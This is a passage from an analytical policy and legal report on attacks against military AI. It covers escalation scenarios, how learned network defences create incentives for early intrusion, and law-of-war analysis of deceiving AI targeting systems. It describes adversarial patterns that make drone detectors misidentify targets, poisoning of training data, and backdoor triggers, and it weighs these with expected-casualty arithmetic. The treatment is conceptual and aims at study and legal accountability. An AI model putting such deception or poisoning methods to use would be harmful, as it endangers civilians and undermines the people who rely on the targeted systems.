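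The Atlantic Council concludes that military AI does not by itself escalate a conflict, because governments respond to the choice of target, the damage and the deaths. The exercise supports this for attacks carried out with AI, but it is weaker evidence about attacks on AI, because the drones belonged to the aggressor and NATO was trying to stop them. Participants did not have to decide what to do after discovering that NATO's own software had misled them.

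The ranking also depends on who took part. The Atlantic Council notes elsewhere that many experts, some of them Russian, class a nuclear pulse as electronic or information warfare and would not apply the usual nuclear restraints to it. Escalation depends as much on the other side's judgement as on what Western experts would find acceptable, and a workshop in Washington can show only the latter.

The scenarios combine two questions: whether AI gives armed forces a real strategic advantage, and whether adversaries feel more threatened by it.

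| | Adversaries feel no more threatened | Adversaries feel more threatened |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives a real advantage | "Guarded opportunism": sabotage and disinformation increase, but stay below the level of war | "Brave new world": machines fight too fast for people to intervene, and states develop nuclear pulse weapons against AI |
| AI gives no decisive advantage | "AI fatigue": a comparison case | "Minority report": states race for advantages that do not exist |

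The Atlantic Council considers guarded opportunism the most plausible scenario and AI fatigue the least. The risk of escalation is low in guarded opportunism, largely because the scenario assumes that adversaries feel no more threatened, so the low risk should not count as separate evidence that attacks on AI are manageable.

### Where the two studies disagree

The Atlantic Council holds that AI creates no new kinds of vulnerability, and RAND Europe calls for treating attacks on AI as more than a technical problem. These positions are compatible because both organizations expect the consequences to become more serious as armed forces come to depend on AI. Both also warn that people may mistake sabotage for malfunction, or malfunction for sabotage.

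The Atlantic Council and RAND Europe do disagree about whether familiar remedies are enough. In the future that the Atlantic Council considers most plausible, disciplined cyber security and reliable power supplies keep the risks manageable, and better engineering helps NATO identify attacks sooner. RAND Europe also wants more robust systems, but argues that governments need plans for recognising and responding to an attack that could affect a crisis. RAND Europe has the stronger case on evasion, because network security does little to prevent it.

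Their advice on what to tell an adversary also differs. The Atlantic Council wants NATO to "deter by ambiguity", hiding how its sensitive AI works while appearing resilient. RAND Europe wants clear red lines and channels for talking to competitors. A government could keep its models secret and still announce which attacks it would treat as grave. But an enemy cannot deliberately avoid systems that support nuclear forces unless it knows which ones they are, so a government has to choose between hiding that information and reducing the risk of an unintended attack on those systems.

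The Atlantic Council also recommends giving commanders authority in advance to respond when time is short. This prevents paralysis during a real attack, but it leaves less time to discover that an apparent attack is a malfunction. Advance authority therefore makes more sense for switching to a backup system, which does little harm if the alarm is false, than for retaliation.

Better exercises could settle part of the argument if organisers secretly introduced either an attack or an ordinary fault into a headquarters' software, then recorded how often staff identified the cause and how long they took. Scenarios cannot provide these measurements, but they can help planners find decisions that nobody has prepared for, such as who would telephone Moscow if an early-warning model failed, and identify measures that would help in many possible futures.

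Vivid scenarios can also seem more likely than they are. Suppose an attack on a conventional system leads to nuclear war only if it reaches equipment that nuclear forces use, the victim notices, takes it for preparation for a nuclear strike, decides to respond with force, and the other side answers with nuclear weapons. If each of these five steps has a 50 per cent chance, given the ones before it, the chain has a 3 per cent chance. At 70 per cent each, it has a 17 per cent chance. Few experts could defend one of those estimates over the other, yet the two would justify very different policies. Agreement among workshop participants does little to settle which is right, because they have read the same literature and heard one another's arguments.

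### Why learned defences may encourage early intrusion

Attacks on AI may also cause trouble before any fighting starts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers a future in which states protect their computer networks with machine-learning models that detect and block intruders. An attacker has to know a specific flaw in such a model to deceive it reliably. If outsiders cannot access the model, the best time to find or create a flaw may be during development, when an intruder could study the model or sabotage its training. The attacker therefore has to break in long before it plans to use the flaw.

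The defender has a similar incentive to enter its enemy's network. Training a model to resist one kind of deception tends to leave it vulnerable to another, so the defender needs to know which kind its enemy has prepared, and it may have no other way to find out.

Both sides then have reason to break in early, and neither can easily tell why the other has done so. Suppose country A copies files describing B's attack tools, intending only to harden its own defences. B discovers the intrusion but cannot tell whether A also took information about B's defensive model. If A did, B's defences are weaker whatever A intended. B may respond by breaking into A's systems, or decide in a crisis to use its attack before A can neutralise it.

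CSET calls this forecast "necessarily speculative", and the evidence for its main assumption is mixed. The more easily attacks transfer from a substitute model, the less an attacker gains by breaking in to study the real one. Attacks transferred well in RAND's small image test but less well in tests on larger models. States also break into one another's networks for many other reasons, so learned defences would add to an existing incentive, and the size of the increase might be hard to detect.

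CSET advises the United States and its allies to be cautious in their offensive operations and to communicate with adversaries to clarify intentions. By contrast, *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post on the Lieber Institute's law-of-war site at West Point, recommends that the United States poison adversaries' training data through covert action, under the US law governing such operations. A government cannot reassure a rival about an operation it denies conducting. It may also lose control of the effects. According to Homeland Security News Wire, corrupting data to fool a targeting system can cause economic losses, civilian harm and escalation.

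### When deceiving an AI is itself an attack

No law-of-war treaty deals specifically with deceiving AI, so lawyers rely on general rules. Many of these are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified, though it accepts some of the same rules as customary law. The protocol permits ruses, such as camouflage, decoys and false information, provided they break no other rule. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, starts from the position that most deception of AI is a ruse. If a decoy leads a drone to strike the wrong place, the strike is still the act of the side that launched the drone, as it would be if misdirection had caused a bomb to miss.

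In law, however, an "attack" is an act of violence, and the side that makes one must check that the target is military, take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A sticker is not itself violent, but since cyber operations became common, lawyers have increasingly judged an act by its violent effects, and many require that those effects be intended or foreseeable. Kwik applies the same test to AI. A side that makes a deceptive pattern has made an attack in the legal sense, and takes on these duties, if it can foresee that the pattern will cause death, injury or damage.

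The Oslo Manual, a non-binding text that legal experts published in 2020, shifts the duties only to a hacker who chooses what the weapon will hit, or who intends it to strike civilians or strike indiscriminately. If the hacker merely foresees indiscriminate strikes, the weapon's owner keeps the duties, though the hacker may breach a general duty to take care of civilians. The lawyer William Boothby similarly distinguishes a "parry", in which someone pushes violence away without choosing where it lands. Kwik goes further than both because an owner often cannot detect a deceptive pattern until the weapon has responded to it, so if only the owner had to consider civilians, nobody would be in a position to protect them.

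### A worked example

Suppose the brigade from the earlier examples sends out 20 armed drones that strike whatever their detectors report as a launcher, and no person checks the picture. The enemy lays painted sheets that the detectors mistake for launchers in fields beside a road, and expects 12 of the drones to strike them. Civilian buses use the road. If each of those strikes has a 5 per cent chance of hitting a bus, and kills ten people when it does, the enemy should expect

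12 × 0.05 × 10 = 6 civilian deaths

The enemy wants only to make the other side waste its drones. But because the enemy knows about the buses, the sheets count as its own attack under Kwik's approach. The enemy would therefore have to take feasible precautions, such as moving the sheets away from the road. If that cut the chance of hitting a bus to 0.5 per cent, the expected deaths would fall to 0.6, and the sheets would still divert just as many drones. The enemy would then have no excuse for leaving the sheets near the road.

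The Oslo Manual's approach would probably also require the enemy to move the sheets, under its general duty of care. The two approaches differ if no safer field is available. Kwik would then require the enemy to judge whether six expected deaths are excessive compared with the launchers it hopes to save. The law sets no formula for weighing the two, but an enemy that found the deaths excessive would have to leave the sheets in storage. The Oslo approach would not require this comparison.

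The legal position changes with what the enemy tries to achieve.

| What the enemy does | Result on Kwik's approach |
|---|---|
| Lays the sheets far from any civilians | A lawful ruse |
| Puts launcher patterns on buses so that the drones strike them | An unlawful attack on civilians by the enemy, and possibly a war crime |
| Makes the drones strike the brigade's own vehicles | An attack by the enemy, lawful if it respects the rules that protect civilians |
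| Makes its own launchers invisible to the detector | Usually lawful, like camouflage |

In every row, the brigade has to monitor its drones, make them reasonably resistant to deception, and intervene if it learns that they are endangering civilians. Kwik limits these duties to deceptions that the brigade could have foreseen and identified. That limit is fair to a careful brigade, but a brigade could benefit from not looking for weaknesses unless courts also ask what proper testing would have revealed.

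Test results can matter legally as well as technically. Geairon (2026) argues in *Deciding under algorithms* that decision-support software does not change the rules on attack but does change what commanders can foresee in practice. If a brigade's red team reports that painted sheets fool the detector on its drones, a commander who sends those drones along a busy road the next day cannot claim that such an error was unforeseeable.

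### Perfidy and false civilians

Some deceptions are forbidden even if they affect only soldiers. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law requires them to protect you, intending to betray that belief. Protocol I forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy in this way, for example by feigning surrender and then shooting. Separate rules forbid misuse of the red cross emblem.

A pattern might make the brigade's detector label a launcher as an ambulance. Kwik tentatively prefers the view that this is not perfidy if only software is involved, because the rule is about human belief and a program merely carries out its instructions. He finds the case for perfidy stronger if an operator sees the label and cancels a strike. It may also matter whether the enemy chose the label "ambulance" or only wanted to avoid "launcher" and got "ambulance" by chance.

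The rule's purpose is a reason to apply it more strictly. If launchers often pass as ambulances, armies will program their drones to ignore the "ambulance" label, and real ambulances will lose the protection it gives them. That harm would be the same whether the pattern had fooled a person or a program.

A related trick would make a detector report dozens of civilians on the roof of an arms depot, so that the drone calls off its strike. The law forbids using real civilians this way, as human shields. Kwik is inclined to think that faking civilians is not human shielding, because it puts nobody in danger, though he accepts that lawyers could argue either side. Here too, an army that discovered the trick might trust its detector less when the civilians were real.

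### Poisoning before a war, and proving who did what

These rules apply during armed conflict, but an enemy might poison training data years earlier. The Lieber Institute's *Year Ahead 2026* explains that preparing for a war does not bring the law of war into force, and that later harm does not make the law apply to the earlier act. Human rights law may cover some cases, but it has limits when a state acts abroad or conceals its role. The post proposes reviving the Martens Clause, which holds that the principles of humanity and public conscience still protect people where no treaty does. The clause gives judges little guidance on which data a state may corrupt.

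The gap is smaller for backdoors, because an enemy that plants one in peacetime still has to expose the model to the trigger. If it does so during a war, the law of war governs that act. Kwik considers backdoors the most likely of these methods to count as attacks, since the enemy largely controls when and how the weapon fails. An enemy that uses general poisoning may not know where the defender will use the damaged model, or whether the defender will use it at all.

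Proving responsibility is harder than assigning it. Intent decides many of the cases above, and investigators would have to infer it from the design of the deception. They could infer a purpose from a backdoor that makes drones strike only buses, but very little from a pattern that lowers accuracy everywhere. The side that owns the AI usually holds the evidence, including the model and the drone's logs, and after a strike on civilians it has an interest in blaming the enemy. Kwik urges owners to keep proper records and investigate their failures. A government that wanted outsiders to believe its account would also have to let an independent party examine those records.
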